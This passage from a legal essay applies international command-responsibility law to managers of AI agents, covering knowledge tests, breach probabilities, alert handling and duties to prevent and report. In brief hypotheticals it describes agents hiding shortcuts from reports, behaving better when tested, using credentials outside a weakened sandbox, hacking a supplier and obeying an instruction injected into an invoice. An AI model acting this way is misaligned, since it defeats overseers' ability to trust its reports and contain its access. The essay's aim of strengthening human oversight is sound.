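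A report can also be unintelligible, either to everyone or only to the person who receives it. If an agent produces 40 pages of numbers that no engineer could interpret, a court could not infer that the supervisor knew what they meant. But suppose an accountant gets an alert that her agent has obtained "administrator scope", and any technician could tell her that it can now read the whole company's email. She should treat the alert much like the plainly incomplete reports in the Hostages case and ask what it means.

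Self-written reports are the most troublesome kind, because the agent that made the mistake also describes it. If an agent writes that it paid an invoice without authority, the supervisor has notice, whatever the form of the message. If it writes that all invoices are in order, she has no warning. Under the Čelebići test this would usually protect her, unless she already had reason to distrust the agent. The stricter test would probably not let her rely on such summaries alone. Buchan and Tsagourias say a commander has to scrutinise the information a weapon gives him instead of treating it as reliable. Stuxnet shows why, although it deceived its targets rather than the people who deployed it. It recorded the sensor readings of healthy centrifuges and played them back to the plant's operators while it wrecked the machines.

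An agent's reports can mislead even if nobody built it to deceive. If training penalises an agent for admitting that it took a shortcut, the agent may keep taking shortcuts and learn not to mention them. A supervisor who sees fewer admissions might then conclude that the agent is improving. She would learn more from a record that the agent did not write, such as a bank statement showing the payments made.

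### When some breach is nearly certain

A supervisor may be almost sure that a breach is coming without being able to say which task will produce it. Suppose an agent commits a serious breach with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent. It gets through one task safely with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* tasks with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one breach is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and the agent does 1,000 tasks a day, the results are:

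| Period | Tasks | Chance of at least one breach | Average number of breaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One task | 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| One day | 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 90 days | 90,000 | 99.99% | 9 |

Both the ICTY's statute and the Rome Statute refer to subordinates who are "about to commit" crimes. That phrase is hard to apply to an AI agent that has a 99.99% chance of completing each task without a breach.

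Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which sets the ICC's standard for intent, someone can intend a consequence if he is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Thomas Lubanga Dyilo against his conviction* (2014) interpreted "will occur" as virtual certainty. This standard applies to perpetrators, and a superior under Article 28 need not intend anything. But if a court required virtual certainty for a superior's actual knowledge, the chance for one day would fall far short, and 95% probably would too.

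Over 90 days, the chance of avoiding a breach is about 1 in 8,000, so a breach is surely a virtual certainty. But the supervisor knows the same thing about the agent in every row of the table, and a prosecutor could establish virtual certainty against anyone by choosing a long enough period. By the same reasoning, any general with a large enough army would be guilty, since he can be sure that some soldier will eventually commit a crime. Even the commission that convicted Yamashita thought it absurd to call a general a murderer whenever one of his men killed somebody.

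A statistic of this kind may give the supervisor reason to know of a breach, because the Strugar ruling requires only notice of a risk, but it is not knowledge that a breach is about to happen. A daily chance of nearly one in ten that the agent will make a large unauthorised payment sounds alarming enough to count as notice. It also concerns the supervisor's own agent, so it is more specific than the information about the general situation in Bagilishema.

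A supervisor who has notice of a risk is supposed to inquire, but no inquiry will reveal which of tomorrow's 1,000 tasks will go wrong. The trial judges in Strugar's case similarly doubted that more investigation before the attack would have put him in a better position. The appeal judges noted this and still held that notice of the risk was enough.

The supervisor can act without knowing which task will fail. If she adds a check that catches 99 breaches out of 100, the chance of at least one getting through in 30 days drops from 95% to about 3%. It seems fairer to judge her on whether she should have run the agent with that breach rate and no check than to pretend that she foresaw a particular payment. An acceptable rate would depend on the harm, so one error in 10,000 would be excellent for filing receipts but too many if each error emptied a pension account.

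The formula also assumes that breaches are independent, which is doubtful when all the agents are copies of one program. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes except when it gets a batch of oddly formatted invoices, which has a 1% chance of happening each day and causes ten breaches. The average is still one breach per 10,000 tasks. The chance of any breach in 30 days falls to 26%, but the first breach in a batch is a warning that nine more will follow.

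### What test results tell a supervisor

A supervisor won't know the true value of *p*, but she may have the developer's test results. Suppose the developer runs two of its models in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) that testers have weakened on purpose, to see whether the models will use passwords or files from outside it. The older model does so in 40% of scenarios and the newer one in 3%.

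A supervisor cannot put these rates into the formula, because the tests put the model in front of a weak barrier and most office tasks do not. A rate of 3% per task therefore does not mean that an agent doing 1,000 tasks a day would misuse 30 passwords or files a day. The figures describe how the model tends to behave when it has the opportunity, which makes them closer to the Čelebići judges' example of soldiers with a violent character.

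The older model's 40% is about as clear as notice can be. A supervisor who knew of it and left an administrator's password in a folder the agent could open would struggle to argue that she had no reason to inquire. The newer model's 3% is probably notice too, since the risk need not be substantial, although a court might expect less of her. In both cases, she would have notice that the agent might cross a boundary to use something within reach but, on the reasoning in Krnojelac, not that it might invent figures in a tax return.

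Whether she had the information is a separate question. If the vendor sent her the results with the contract, they were available to her even if she never opened the file. If they appeared only on the developer's website, the Čelebići test may not be met, but the stricter test probably would be, because a reasonable supervisor looks up what the developer says about the model she is about to use. Buchan and Tsagourias would count technical reports of a defect, and even press stories, towards what a commander should have known. Under their argument about software updates, a supervisor who kept using the older model after its successor became available to her would need a good reason.

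A low breach rate in testing may understate the real rate, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it does in real use. A clean record is also weaker evidence than people tend to assume. After 1,000 tests without a breach, a firm can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, the agent in the example above would commit three breaches a day. The firm would need about 30,000 clean tests to be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

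### First and second failures

In a post for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, the law professor Chris Jenks compares a weapon system that has a human crew with one that relies on AI. Each mistakes a school for an enemy command post and destroys it. Their commander knows this, sends both out again, and they go on hitting the wrong buildings. Jenks thinks a commander becomes criminally liable if they knew or should have known that using either system would violate the law, and could have stopped it. But if the AI's first mistake was not reasonably foreseeable, nobody is criminally liable for it. He points out that the law already accepts this result for human mistakes, and asks people who find it intolerable for AI to explain why.

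His answer seems right for an unforeseeable failure, but some first failures are foreseeable. The supervisor may have had test results, a warning from the vendor, or a record of near misses. For example, the agent may have tried to open the payroll system nine times, blocked each time by a permission setting, before it succeeded on the tenth. Under "should have known", the supervisor would also have to show that reasonable checks would not have revealed the problem.

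Jenks adds that a weapon that keeps learning after its official review may learn the wrong thing, and that other people have already decided how much risk to build into it before it reaches the commander. An office agent that saves notes from earlier tasks can also change after the tests, so its supervisor may know less about it in December than she did in June. A reasonable supervisor would probably repeat the tests from time to time.

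A second failure is harder to excuse because the first gave the commander the information he lacked. In the Hadžihasanović appeal, however, the judges held that knowing of past crimes and failing to punish them does not by itself mean a commander knows the same men will commit more. Depending on the circumstances, the past crimes may still be alarming enough to require an inquiry. The judges took them seriously because soldiers who go unpunished are likely to think their commander accepts what they did.

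That reason hardly applies to software, but a stronger one does. Remorse or fear may keep a soldier from repeating an offence. An agent with the same model, instructions and permissions as before is likely to repeat its mistake whenever it gets the same kind of input, and so are its copies. A supervisor who restarts it unchanged therefore has less excuse than an officer who gives a soldier a second chance. If she has removed the permission that made the breach possible, the earlier failure is much weaker evidence of what the agent will do next.

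How similar a second failure must be to the first depends on how broadly one describes the first. Suppose an agent pays a supplier £15,000 instead of £1,500 because it misreads a decimal point. If that puts its supervisor on notice of any kind of mistake, she is to blame for every mistake the agent makes afterwards. If it puts her on notice only of misread decimal points from that supplier, almost no later mistake will count as a second failure. The Krnojelac ruling suggests a description between these two, based on the kind of breach. The overpayment would then be notice that the agent might pay out money it should not, whoever receives it and whatever the reason, but not that it might delete records.

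Failures at other companies also matter, because they can give the vendor notice of a problem long before most of its customers have it. If the same agent works for 300 companies, each supervisor may see one overpayment and think it a fluke, while the vendor's support desk has seen all 300.

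## The separate rule for civilian superiors

If the Rome Statute covered the manager of an AI agent at all, she would come under Article 28(b), which requires a prosecutor to prove more than the test for commanders does. The case for copying this civilian rule for agent supervisors depends largely on whether the reasons states gave for it in 1998 also apply to software.

### What Article 28(b) requires

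Whether a superior falls under paragraph (a), for military commanders, or paragraph (b) depends on what they do, not on whether they wear a uniform. A politician who in practice runs a militia falls under (a), as someone "effectively acting as a military commander", while a hospital director falls under (b).

Under the Rome Statute's *Responsibility of commanders and other superiors*, a civilian superior must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. Each part of that phrase helps the defence. She could not have disregarded information that did not exist. The information must point clearly to crimes, whereas a military commander at the ICTY could be put on notice by information that showed only a risk of them. She must also have disregarded it consciously, which seems to exclude someone who was careless or forgot.

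The law is unsettled on how aware a civilian superior must have been. On a narrow reading, she must have read and understood the information. William Fenrick, a former legal adviser to the ICTY's prosecutors, proposed a wider reading in an early commentary on the Statute. He thought it enough that the information was available and that the superior knew this category of information existed but declined to consult it. The ICC relied on paragraph (b) in its arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin in 2023 and Benjamin Netanyahu in 2024, but neither warrant settles the point.

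The next clause limits liability to crimes that "concerned activities that were within the effective responsibility and control of the superior". Suppose the hospital director learns that two porters spend their weekends killing villagers with a militia. She could dismiss them, but the clause is not met because the killings have nothing to do with the activities she is responsible for. It would be met if the porters wheeled patients out of the wards and handed them to the militia.

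### The reasons given at Rome

The American delegation introduced the civilian paragraph on 16 June 1998, the second day of the Rome conference. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (1998), the American delegate, Ms Borek, had serious doubts about extending command responsibility to civilians but offered the text to help states agree.

Her main argument was that civilians have less power over their subordinates. A commander's authority rests on a system of military discipline that includes punishment, and most countries have nothing comparable for civilians. In some governments, she said, a supervisor could not even dismiss a subordinate. A commander also controlled a lethal force, while a civilian supervisor ran "what might be termed a bureaucracy". She thought control of a lethal force justified convicting commanders for negligence, which was contrary to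 the usual principles of criminal law. Finally, she said commanders were responsible for their troops at all times, while civilian supervisors were responsible for their staff only at work.

*Proposal Submitted by the United States of America for Article 25* (United Nations, 1998) would have made civilians criminally responsible only if they actually knew of the crimes. Israel wanted to add "or ought to have known". Belgium also favoured treating soldiers and civilians equally, but accepted the American draft as a compromise. China opposed any rule for civilians. Australia raised the case of Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader, and warned against a text that did not cover high-ranking civilians who controlled armed forces.

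A working group found a middle position within two weeks. On the Record (1998), a newsletter that followed the conference, quoted its wording on 29 June. A civilian would be liable if he "consciously disregarded information which would have enabled him to conclude" that crimes were taking place. This resembled the wording of Additional Protocol I, and might have covered a superior who had all the necessary information but chose not to draw the conclusion. The final text says "clearly indicated" instead, so the information apparently has to show by itself that crimes are taking place. The newsletter had called the civilian standard "slightly less rigorous" than the military one, but the final wording made the difference more than slight.

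In *The Doctrine of Command Responsibility and Its Application to Superior Civilian Leadership*, Levine calls Article 28 unique in the doctrine's development because it sets different mental standards for soldiers and civilians. In *Superior Responsibility of Civilians for International Crimes Committed in Civilian Settings*, Ronen (2021) considers the distinctions neither absolutely necessary nor workable. She also disputes that customary law extends the doctrine to civilians, though she thinks it should as a matter of policy.

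The American argument about discipline does not really support a lenient knowledge test. A civilian who cannot stop or punish her staff lacks effective control, so she is not liable, whatever she knew. If a prosecutor has proved that a civilian superior could have stopped her staff, the general weakness of civilian discipline is a poor excuse for not finding out what they were doing. The argument about lethal force is better, because people in charge of something dangerous ought to watch it more closely. But that reason also applies to dangerous civilian workplaces, as some in Rwanda had been four years earlier.

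### The director of the tea factory

Alfred Musema joined Rwanda's agriculture ministry and in 1984 became director of the state-owned Gisovu Tea Factory by presidential decree. By 1993 the factory was one of the most successful in the country, according to the ICTR's *Summary of the Judgement in the Alfred Musema Case* (2000). In the spring of 1994, tens of thousands of Tutsi took refuge in the hills of the nearby Bisesero area, and Musema took part in a series of attacks on them.

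The ICTR's *Legal Findings* describe the attacks. On 26 April he arrived at Gitwa Hill in one of the factory's vehicles, with employees in their blue uniforms, and shot into the crowd. About a week later, four factory pick-ups carrying men with the factory's name on their backs followed his car to Rwirambo Hill. On 13 May he helped lead an attack on some 40,000 people at Muyira Hill, and thousands died. At the end of the month, attackers blocked the entrance to the Nyakavumu cave with wood and leaves and set them alight, killing more than 300 people inside.

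Musema's main defence was that he had been elsewhere. The judges accepted that this was true, or might be, for several dates, but not for these attacks. They convicted him both for his own part in the attacks and as the superior of the factory employees who took part.

The judges had to separate his power from his reputation to decide whose superior he was. One witness said people credited him with the powers of a prefect, the head of a province. André Guichaoua, an expert on Rwanda, testified that the factory's jobs and money mattered so much in a poor region that its director could "buy social peace". In its *Factual Findings*, the ICTR accepted that local people, including villagers who worked on the tea plantations, saw him as powerful, but it was not satisfied that he controlled them.

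The employees were different because Musema could hire and remove them. The judges found that he could have dismissed, or threatened to dismiss, those who committed crimes, and that he could have tried to stop them from using the factory's vehicles and uniforms. They also found that he knew, or at least had reason to know, what his staff were doing, because he was at the scene.

The trial judges applied this distinction strictly. They found that Musema had raped a woman during the attack of 13 May and that four other men then raped her, but they did not hold him responsible as the men's superior because nobody had shown that they worked for him. The International Crimes Database's *Alfred Musema v. The Prosecutor* records that he received a life sentence for genocide and crimes against humanity. In November 2001, appeal judges overturned the rape conviction on new evidence and upheld the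 sentence.

The trial judges found that Musema had legal authority over employees on factory premises and while they were doing their jobs elsewhere, but did not explain how this covered killing refugees on a hillside, which was not part of their jobs. The judges seem to have relied on his power to dismiss employees and to withhold the vehicles. They did not need to say more, because the ICTR's statute had no clause about the superior's field of activity. Under Article 28(b), a prosecutor might succeed over employees who drove attackers to the hills in factory pick-ups, but probably not over an employee who walked there in his own clothes.

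The case is good evidence of what civilian control looks like but is little help with the knowledge test, because Musema was present and carrying a rifle. Such direct involvement is typical, according to Ronen, who finds that courts have rarely convicted civilians as superiors, and have generally done so in addition to holding them directly responsible.

### Does civilian control have to be military in kind?

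The Čelebići trial judges said in 1998 that the doctrine covers civilians only if their degree of control is "similar to that of military commanders". Some lawyers took this to mean that a civilian needs something like an officer's disciplinary powers. Few civilians have such powers, so on that reading the doctrine would rarely apply to civilians outside armed groups.

The ICTY's judgment on Zlatko Aleksovski, the following year, pointed the other way. He was the warden of Kaonik prison in central Bosnia, where guards mistreated Muslim detainees. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law quotes the judges as saying that authority can be inferred from a civilian's ability to give the perpetrators orders and punish them. But they did not require a civilian superior to have the power to punish. In a passage that Case Matrix Network reproduces, they said it was enough that he could report crimes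 to the proper authorities, if someone in his position was expected to do so and his reports were likely to lead to an investigation or disciplinary measures.

The two judgments are easier to reconcile than they look. In the case of the Rwandan mayor Bagilishema, the ICTR's appeal judges explained that a civilian superior must have effective control to the same degree as a military commander, but need not exercise it in the same way.

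Nahimana's power over the radio station RTLM was even less like an officer's. When its presenters attacked the UN peacekeepers in mid-1994, he intervened and the attacks stopped. The appeal judges treated this as evidence that he could also have stopped the incitement against Tutsi. In 2007 they set aside the findings that he was directly responsible for the broadcasts, but upheld his conviction as a superior and sentenced him to 30 years in prison. His case is an important exception to Ronen's generalisation.

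The rule about reporting matters for AI agents because many managers cannot shut an agent down themselves. Suppose an operations manager has to ask the IT department to suspend an agent, and the department nearly always does so within ten minutes. Under the reasoning in Aleksovski, she has control over anything the agent does that takes longer than ten minutes. A colleague in marketing could send the same request, but he is not the agent's superior because nobody expects him to watch it.

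### Do the reasons hold for AI agents?

Most of the American reasons are weaker for an agent's manager than for a civil servant with human staff.

| Reason given at Rome | For the manager of an AI agent |
| --- | --- |
| Civilians lack a system of punishment | True, but she can stop an agent without threatening it |
| Some subordinates are impossible to dismiss | Rarely a problem, unless the firm cannot operate without the agent |
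| Civilians run a bureaucracy, not a lethal force | Depends on what the agent can reach |
| Negligence does not belong in ordinary criminal law | A good reason if the penalty is prison, much less so if it is a fine |
| Staff have lives outside work | An agent does not, though it may stray from its task |

Managers can also watch AI agents more closely than employers can watch their staff. A manager can record everything an agent reads and types, replay it a week later, and hold each of its payments until somebody has looked at it. No firm could decently do all of this to a clerk. If civilian superiors deserve a lenient test because they have less control over their subordinates, an agent's manager has a weaker claim to it than almost any employer.

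The manager's best argument for leniency is that she may not understand the agent's behavior. A manager who has supervised clerks for 20 years has some idea of the signs of dishonesty, such as a clerk who never takes a holiday and gets upset when somebody else opens his files. An agent shows none of these signs. It may reconcile a difficult set of accounts perfectly and then pay a false invoice because the document contained a line of text instructing it to. The manager could have every relevant fact on her screen and not see the problem, and the "clearly indicated" standard would protect her.

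But the "should have known" standard also makes some allowance for a manager who doesn't understand the agent, since it depends on what a reasonable manager in her position would have known. If nobody at the firm understands the agent, the fault lies mostly with whoever chose to deploy it. Her lack of understanding is therefore a good reason to be lenient with her, but not with her firm.

The argument about lethal force suggests a better dividing line than the one between soldiers and civilians. If danger justifies the stricter test, the choice of test should depend on what the agent can do. The manager of an agent that can change patients' drug doses or empty customers' accounts should answer for what she should have known. The conscious-disregard test is strict enough for an agent that books meeting rooms. At Rome, South Africa's delegate similarly proposed treating officers with purely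 administrative command like civilian superiors.

The limit to the superior's own field also needs some adjustment. Suppose a firm uses an agent only to match invoices, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers. Its manager could say that hacking was never among the activities she was responsible for. That would be a bad excuse if she gave the agent the internet access it used, because dangerous agents are often those that go beyond their task. A civilian rule should define her field by the access she controls rather than by the task she intended for the agent, much as the ICTR judges looked at Musema's control of the pick-ups.

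### One alert under two tests

Suppose a housing charity uses an agent to pay landlords. On a Friday afternoon, the monitoring software emails the manager that the agent has changed a landlord's bank details without approval, and that £48,000 is due to go to the new account on Monday. She sees the subject line during a meeting, means to read the email later, and forgets. On Monday the money goes to a fraudster.

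This is an easy case under the "should have known" standard. A reasonable manager would have read that email before the payment went out, and this manager had the whole weekend to stop it. Why she forgot hardly matters, unless she was ill or her employer had sent her more alerts than she could read.

She would probably not be liable under the "consciously disregarded" standard. The email was clear enough, since it named the change and the missing approval, but forgetting an email is not the same as deciding to ignore it. To convict her, a prosecutor would need evidence that she had read it and let the payment go ahead anyway. Fenrick's wider reading would also cover a manager who knew that such emails went to a particular folder and chose never to open it, but not this manager, who meant to look.

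The wording of the alert can also change the result. Suppose the email had said only "Agent PAY-02: anomaly score 0.83". A reasonable manager would still ask what that meant, so she could fail the stricter test if she didn't ask. Under Article 28(b)'s test she could delete the email, because it does not clearly indicate anything.

### The advantage of not looking

The "consciously disregarded" standard gives managers a reason not to read alerts. Suppose two managers each get 500 alerts a month. One opens them all, and her records show that she read the serious one and did nothing. Those records could convict her. The other opens none, so he can say he never knew about the problem. Under a "should have known" standard, he could be convicted anyway.

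Firms have the same incentive. A company that wanted to protect its managers could buy monitoring software that produces vague scores instead of plain sentences, or send clear alerts to a mailbox nobody reads. These choices may be harder to detect than a manager's refusal to read her email, and they would affect everyone who supervised the agent.

Many legal systems have a rule on wilful blindness, which treats people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. Under the US Supreme Court's version, set out in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must believe it is highly probable that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. In that case, a company bought a deep fryer without US patent markings in Hong Kong and copied it. The company then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The Court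 held that this was wilful blindness.

A manager who gets two alerts about payments that really were unauthorised, and then sets up a filter to delete any further alerts, would probably meet both conditions. Someone who never thought to turn the alerts on would meet neither, because the Court distinguished wilful blindness from negligence and even from recklessness. The rule therefore applies to people who already suspect something, and it may miss those who look least, because they may never have enough information to become suspicious.

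The rule for civilian superiors might work better for agents than for employees in one respect, because firms can measure how often an agent goes wrong. If a manager has been told that her agent makes about three unauthorised payments a month, and she switches off the alerts on the first day of the month, she must believe that at least one such payment is very likely by the end of the month.

For everyone else, a legislature would have to create a separate duty to inquire. Company and professional law already contain such duties. The legislature could fine managers who leave serious alerts unread, even if no harm follows, and reserve heavier penalties for those who read them and do nothing. The manager who opened none of his 500 alerts would then be in breach from the first month. To be fair to him, the rule would also have to account for whether his employer had given him time to read them.

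## The duty to prevent, stop and report

A supervisor who reads every alert on time must still act on them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires a superior, military or civilian, to take "all necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power" against crimes. In the leading ruling on those words, the 2018 acquittal of Jean-Pierre Bemba, the judges said that a commander may weigh the drawbacks of acting and need not take every measure available to him. This rule is hard to apply to AI agents, because a supervisor can often end the danger by switching them off, but doing so has drawbacks of its own.

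### Three duties

Article 28 requires superiors to prevent crimes, to repress them, or to submit the matter to the competent authorities. Spadaro quotes the trial judges in Bemba, who held that these are three distinct duties and that a superior can be liable for failing in any one of them. So an officer who learns that his men plan to burn a village, lets them do it and has them arrested the next morning may still be guilty, because he could have prevented the fire.

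The duty to prevent lasts until the crime is over. Buchan and Tsagourias list the trial judges' examples of preventive measures, which include training troops in the law of war, obtaining reports on whether operations were lawful, postponing an operation and removing violent soldiers from a unit. Routine orders to obey the law are not enough if the commander expects a particular crime. The duty to repress begins while a crime is in progress and continues afterwards, when it includes punishing the offenders. A superior who has no power to punish can propose a penalty to somebody who does, or pass the case to the courts.

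### Bemba's troops in the Central African Republic

Bemba was president of the Movement for the Liberation of Congo (MLC), a party with its own army in the north-west of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president, Ange-Félix Patassé, put down a rebellion led by General François Bozizé. The troops stayed until mid-March 2003, murdering, raping and robbing civilians.

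The appeal ruling in the International Criminal Court's *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) lists what Bemba did in response to the allegations against his troops. In November 2002 he made a speech to the troops and met Patassé and the UN's representative in the country, General Cissé. He set up the Mondonga Inquiry, and a court martial tried seven soldiers. The Zongo Commission also looked into the allegations, and a mission went to the town of Sibut to interview local people. He wrote to Cissé to ask for help with an investigation, and to the president of FIDH, a human rights federation that was gathering evidence of the crimes.

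The trial judges called Bemba's measures "a grossly inadequate response" and concluded that he had mainly wanted to protect the MLC's image. They found that the Mondonga Inquiry had not questioned suspects about murder or pursued reports of rape, and that armed MLC soldiers had created a "coercive atmosphere" during the interviews at Sibut. On 21 March 2016 they convicted him as a commander of murder, rape and pillaging. The decision was unanimous, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo acquitted by ICC Appeals Chamber*, and he was serving an 18-year sentence when he won his appeal.

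### Why the majority acquitted him

The appeal judges acquitted Bemba on 8 June 2018 by three votes to two. They ended the proceedings over some of the crimes because the charges had not properly covered them. On the remaining crimes, the majority held that the trial judges had made seven serious errors in finding that he had not done enough. The majority also had concerns about the findings on his control and knowledge but did not rule on them.

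The majority warned against judging a commander with hindsight, because once crimes have happened, anyone can list measures he might have taken, and he will find it very hard to disprove such a list. A court must therefore identify specific steps that he could have taken at the time and that a reasonably diligent commander in a comparable position would have taken. A commander may consider how each measure would affect his military operations, and may choose the least disruptive one if he can reasonably expect it to prevent or repress the crimes.

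On this view, the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating crimes in a foreign country. They had also ignored Bemba's claim, which the prosecution had not disputed at trial, that he had written to the Central African prime minister to ask for an international commission of inquiry.

They had also given too much weight to his motives. The majority agreed that a commander must act in good faith, but said that a wish to protect his army's reputation does not make a measure less reasonable. A commander is also not automatically to blame if an inquiry he set up is poorly done. A court would have to establish that the inquiry's faults were serious, that he knew of them, that they could be corrected and that he had the authority to correct them.

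The trial judges made two other errors. They said Bemba should have moved his troops away from civilians, but the prosecution had not given him proper notice of this point. With notice, he said, he would have argued that moving them was not feasible or risked deaths from friendly fire. The trial judges also never estimated how many crimes the troops committed. The majority reasoned that measures too weak to stop 500 crimes might still have been adequate for the 20 a commander is eventually convicted of.

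### The dissent

Monageng and Hofmański (2018), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański*, would have upheld the conviction. They largely agreed with the majority's general principles but thought it had applied them badly. They called the alleged limits on a remote commander speculative because Bemba could not point to any investigation he had attempted and found impossible. Two of his missions had operated in the Central African Republic at the height of the fighting. The Mondonga Inquiry had included local officials to help with contacts and language, and the dissenters thought this showed that he could overcome the difficulties.

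They were also unpersuaded by the letter to the prime minister, because the witness who mentioned it had never seen it and nobody had put it in evidence. They pointed out that the trial judges had found each measure inadequate before considering Bemba's motives for taking it. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* makes a similar criticism of the majority, though it also argues that the trial judges' analysis had serious problems.

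The dissenters' best point is that the majority never worked out what a reasonable commander in Bemba's position would have done, though it criticised the trial judges for the same omission. It acquitted him because it doubted the trial findings. The dissenters also thought the majority had concentrated too much on the measures he took, when Article 28 punishes a commander for what he failed to do.

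The dissenters seem right about distance, given that Bemba's investigators did reach the country. The majority seems right that he should have had notice of the argument about moving his troops. Its argument about numbers is weaker, even by its own standard that a court must judge measures by the crimes a commander knew or should have known about at the time. A commander with credible reports of 500 crimes should have responded to all 500, even if prosecutors could prove only 20 of them years later. However, the majority thought most of the evidence for more widespread crime was very weak.

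Physical distance is a poor excuse for the supervisor of an AI agent, who can usually stop a program in another country as easily as one in the next room. Another company's computer system can limit her in the way foreign territory limits a commander. If her agent runs on a vendor's servers, she may have to ask the vendor for the records she needs, much as Bemba's investigators needed local help.

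### Measures for AI agents

Most of the superior's duties have a practical equivalent for agents.

| When | What the supervisor or her firm should do | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before deployment | Test the agent, limit its permissions, and train the people who will operate it | Prevent |
| During a run | Send alerts to someone who can act on them, and have a stop that works | Prevent and repress |
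| Afterwards | Withdraw the agent, save the records, then repair and retest it | Repress |
| Afterwards | Report the incident to the vendor, the people harmed and any responsible regulator | Submit to the authorities |

Buchan and Tsagourias want a commander to test a cyber weapon, confine it and protect it from tampering. He must understand the weapon well enough to intervene, but they do not expect him to check every line of code. Spadaro adds that operators should know how a system is likely to malfunction and how to deactivate it. Buchan and Tsagourias also suggest a "capture first" mechanism. Similarly, an office agent could move unwanted files into an archive for 30 days instead of deleting them, which would make its mistakes much easier to undo.

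Scharf and Bazzy call for real-time monitoring and a way to override or halt the system during a run. A stop also has to leave the work in a safe state. Suppose an agent is moving patient records to a new database, and deletes each batch from the old one before the new one has finished saving it. Halting the agent at the wrong moment could lose a batch, so the firm should test the stop on half-finished tasks, not just on an idle agent.

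Sometimes the supervisor can no longer reach the agent. Buchan and Tsagourias think that a commander whose weapon is out of control on an enemy's closed network may have to warn the enemy about it. Likewise, if an office agent has got into a supplier's system and no longer responds, its supervisor should phone the supplier, even if doing so is embarrassing.

After a failure, they say, the commander should have the defect patched and keep the weapon out of the field until it is safe. A firm should do the same with an agent, but first save a copy of its instructions, permissions, model version and logs. If a technician rewrites the instructions before they are saved, it may be impossible to find out what the old ones made the agent do. Scharf and Bazzy expect investigators to rely on such records to trace a system's decisions.

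A new supervisor may inherit an agent with a bad record. International courts have generally refused to hold a commander responsible for failing to punish crimes committed before he took over. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree, but the dispute matters less for agents, because a supervisor's main task after a failure is to prevent another, and she has that duty from her first day. Buchan and Tsagourias give the example of a logic bomb, hidden code that causes damage only when certain conditions are met. A commander who discovers one planted under his predecessor should try to stop it from going off. An office equivalent would be a faulty payment run that a previous manager scheduled for the end of the month.

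Some statutes already require failures to be reported, but reporting does not replace the other measures. In the Bemba case, the prosecution argued that Bemba's letters to outsiders had little value because he had the power to discipline the troops himself. A supervisor who reports a fault to the vendor but leaves the agent running would face the same argument.

If the vendor replies with two vague sentences, the majority's four conditions for blaming a commander for a poor inquiry are a good guide to the supervisor's position. The reply is seriously inadequate and she knows it, which meets two of the conditions. The other two are met if she can insist on a better reply or refuse to restart the agent until she gets one. She could not then defend herself by saying that the investigation was the vendor's job.

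### Can anyone discipline a machine?

The supervisor can do all this but still cannot punish the agent. Spadaro thinks this rules out treating a machine as a subordinate. Its superior could neither discipline it nor refer it to a court, because no court can try it. In her view, someone who can never repress a machine's crimes or submit them to the authorities lacks effective control over it, and so is not its superior. She does not accept reprogramming or deactivation as a substitute for punishment, because they hardly serve its usual aims of retribution, incapacitation, deterrence and rehabilitation.

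This argument probably defines control too narrowly. The ICC defines effective control as the ability to prevent or repress crimes *or* to submit the matter to the authorities, which suggests that one of these abilities is enough. An officer who can stop a massacre by radio has control over his men even if every court in the country has closed. Spadaro could reply that courts can reopen, whereas nobody will ever be able to prosecute a machine. That is a good reason to think that the drafters of Article 28 had only human subordinates in mind, but a weaker reason to say that a person who can stop a machine at any moment does not control it. She also seems wrong about incapacitation, since deactivating an agent is one of the most thorough ways to incapacitate it.

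Buchan and Tsagourias suggested a way round the problem three years before Spadaro. The Rome Statute uses the word "repress", which Bemba's trial judges defined with words such as "subdue", "restrain" and "hold back". None of these requires the subordinate to have a guilty mind. A commander who patches or withdraws a faulty weapon has restrained it, so he can fulfil the duty to repress even though he cannot punish the weapon.

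Their solution depends on the word "repress" in the Rome Statute, since the statutes of the ad hoc tribunals say "punish". It also suits a crime in progress better than one that is over. If an agent has already wiped a client's files, a patch can only prevent the next deletion. The duty to repress past crimes then becomes little more than a second duty to prevent future ones. This is a problem for a reading of Article 28, which lists the two duties separately, but a civilian rule could simply require the patch.

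Scharf and Bazzy would discipline the humans involved instead. This works well when somebody was at fault, such as an operator who turned off a safety check to save time. But Scharf and Bazzy also regard operators and developers as the system's commanders, so the duty to discipline subordinates would partly become a duty to discipline oneself. And if a careful firm's agent fails in a way that nobody could have foreseen, no one deserves discipline. A rule that required it anyway would encourage the firm to blame someone who was not at fault.

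### What correction leaves out

Correcting an agent has some advantages over punishing a soldier. Prison may not reform the soldier, while a repair can reach every copy of the agent overnight. A supervisor can also withdraw an agent on evidence too weak to justify imprisoning a soldier.

But punishment also serves the victims and the public, because a trial can establish openly what happened and declare that it was wrong. A firm can patch an agent without telling anyone. Suppose an agent at a pension company wrongly stops the payments of 400 widows for two months. An engineer fixes the fault, and the only public record is a line in the release notes about "improved handling of marital status", so the widows do not know why their money stopped.

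Fixing the mistake has also cost the company very little. It pays for an afternoon of the engineer's time whether the victims lost £400 or £400,000, whereas courts generally punish worse crimes more severely. If correction is the only consequence, a firm has much less reason to prevent a serious failure than the victims would want.

A civilian rule could supply these missing parts without punishing the agent. It could require the company to report what happened, explain it to the widows and compensate them, even if no individual is found to blame. This is an advantage over Scharf and Bazzy's proposal. If the company had been careless, a regulator could add a fine that rises with the harm.

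### When the off switch is always available

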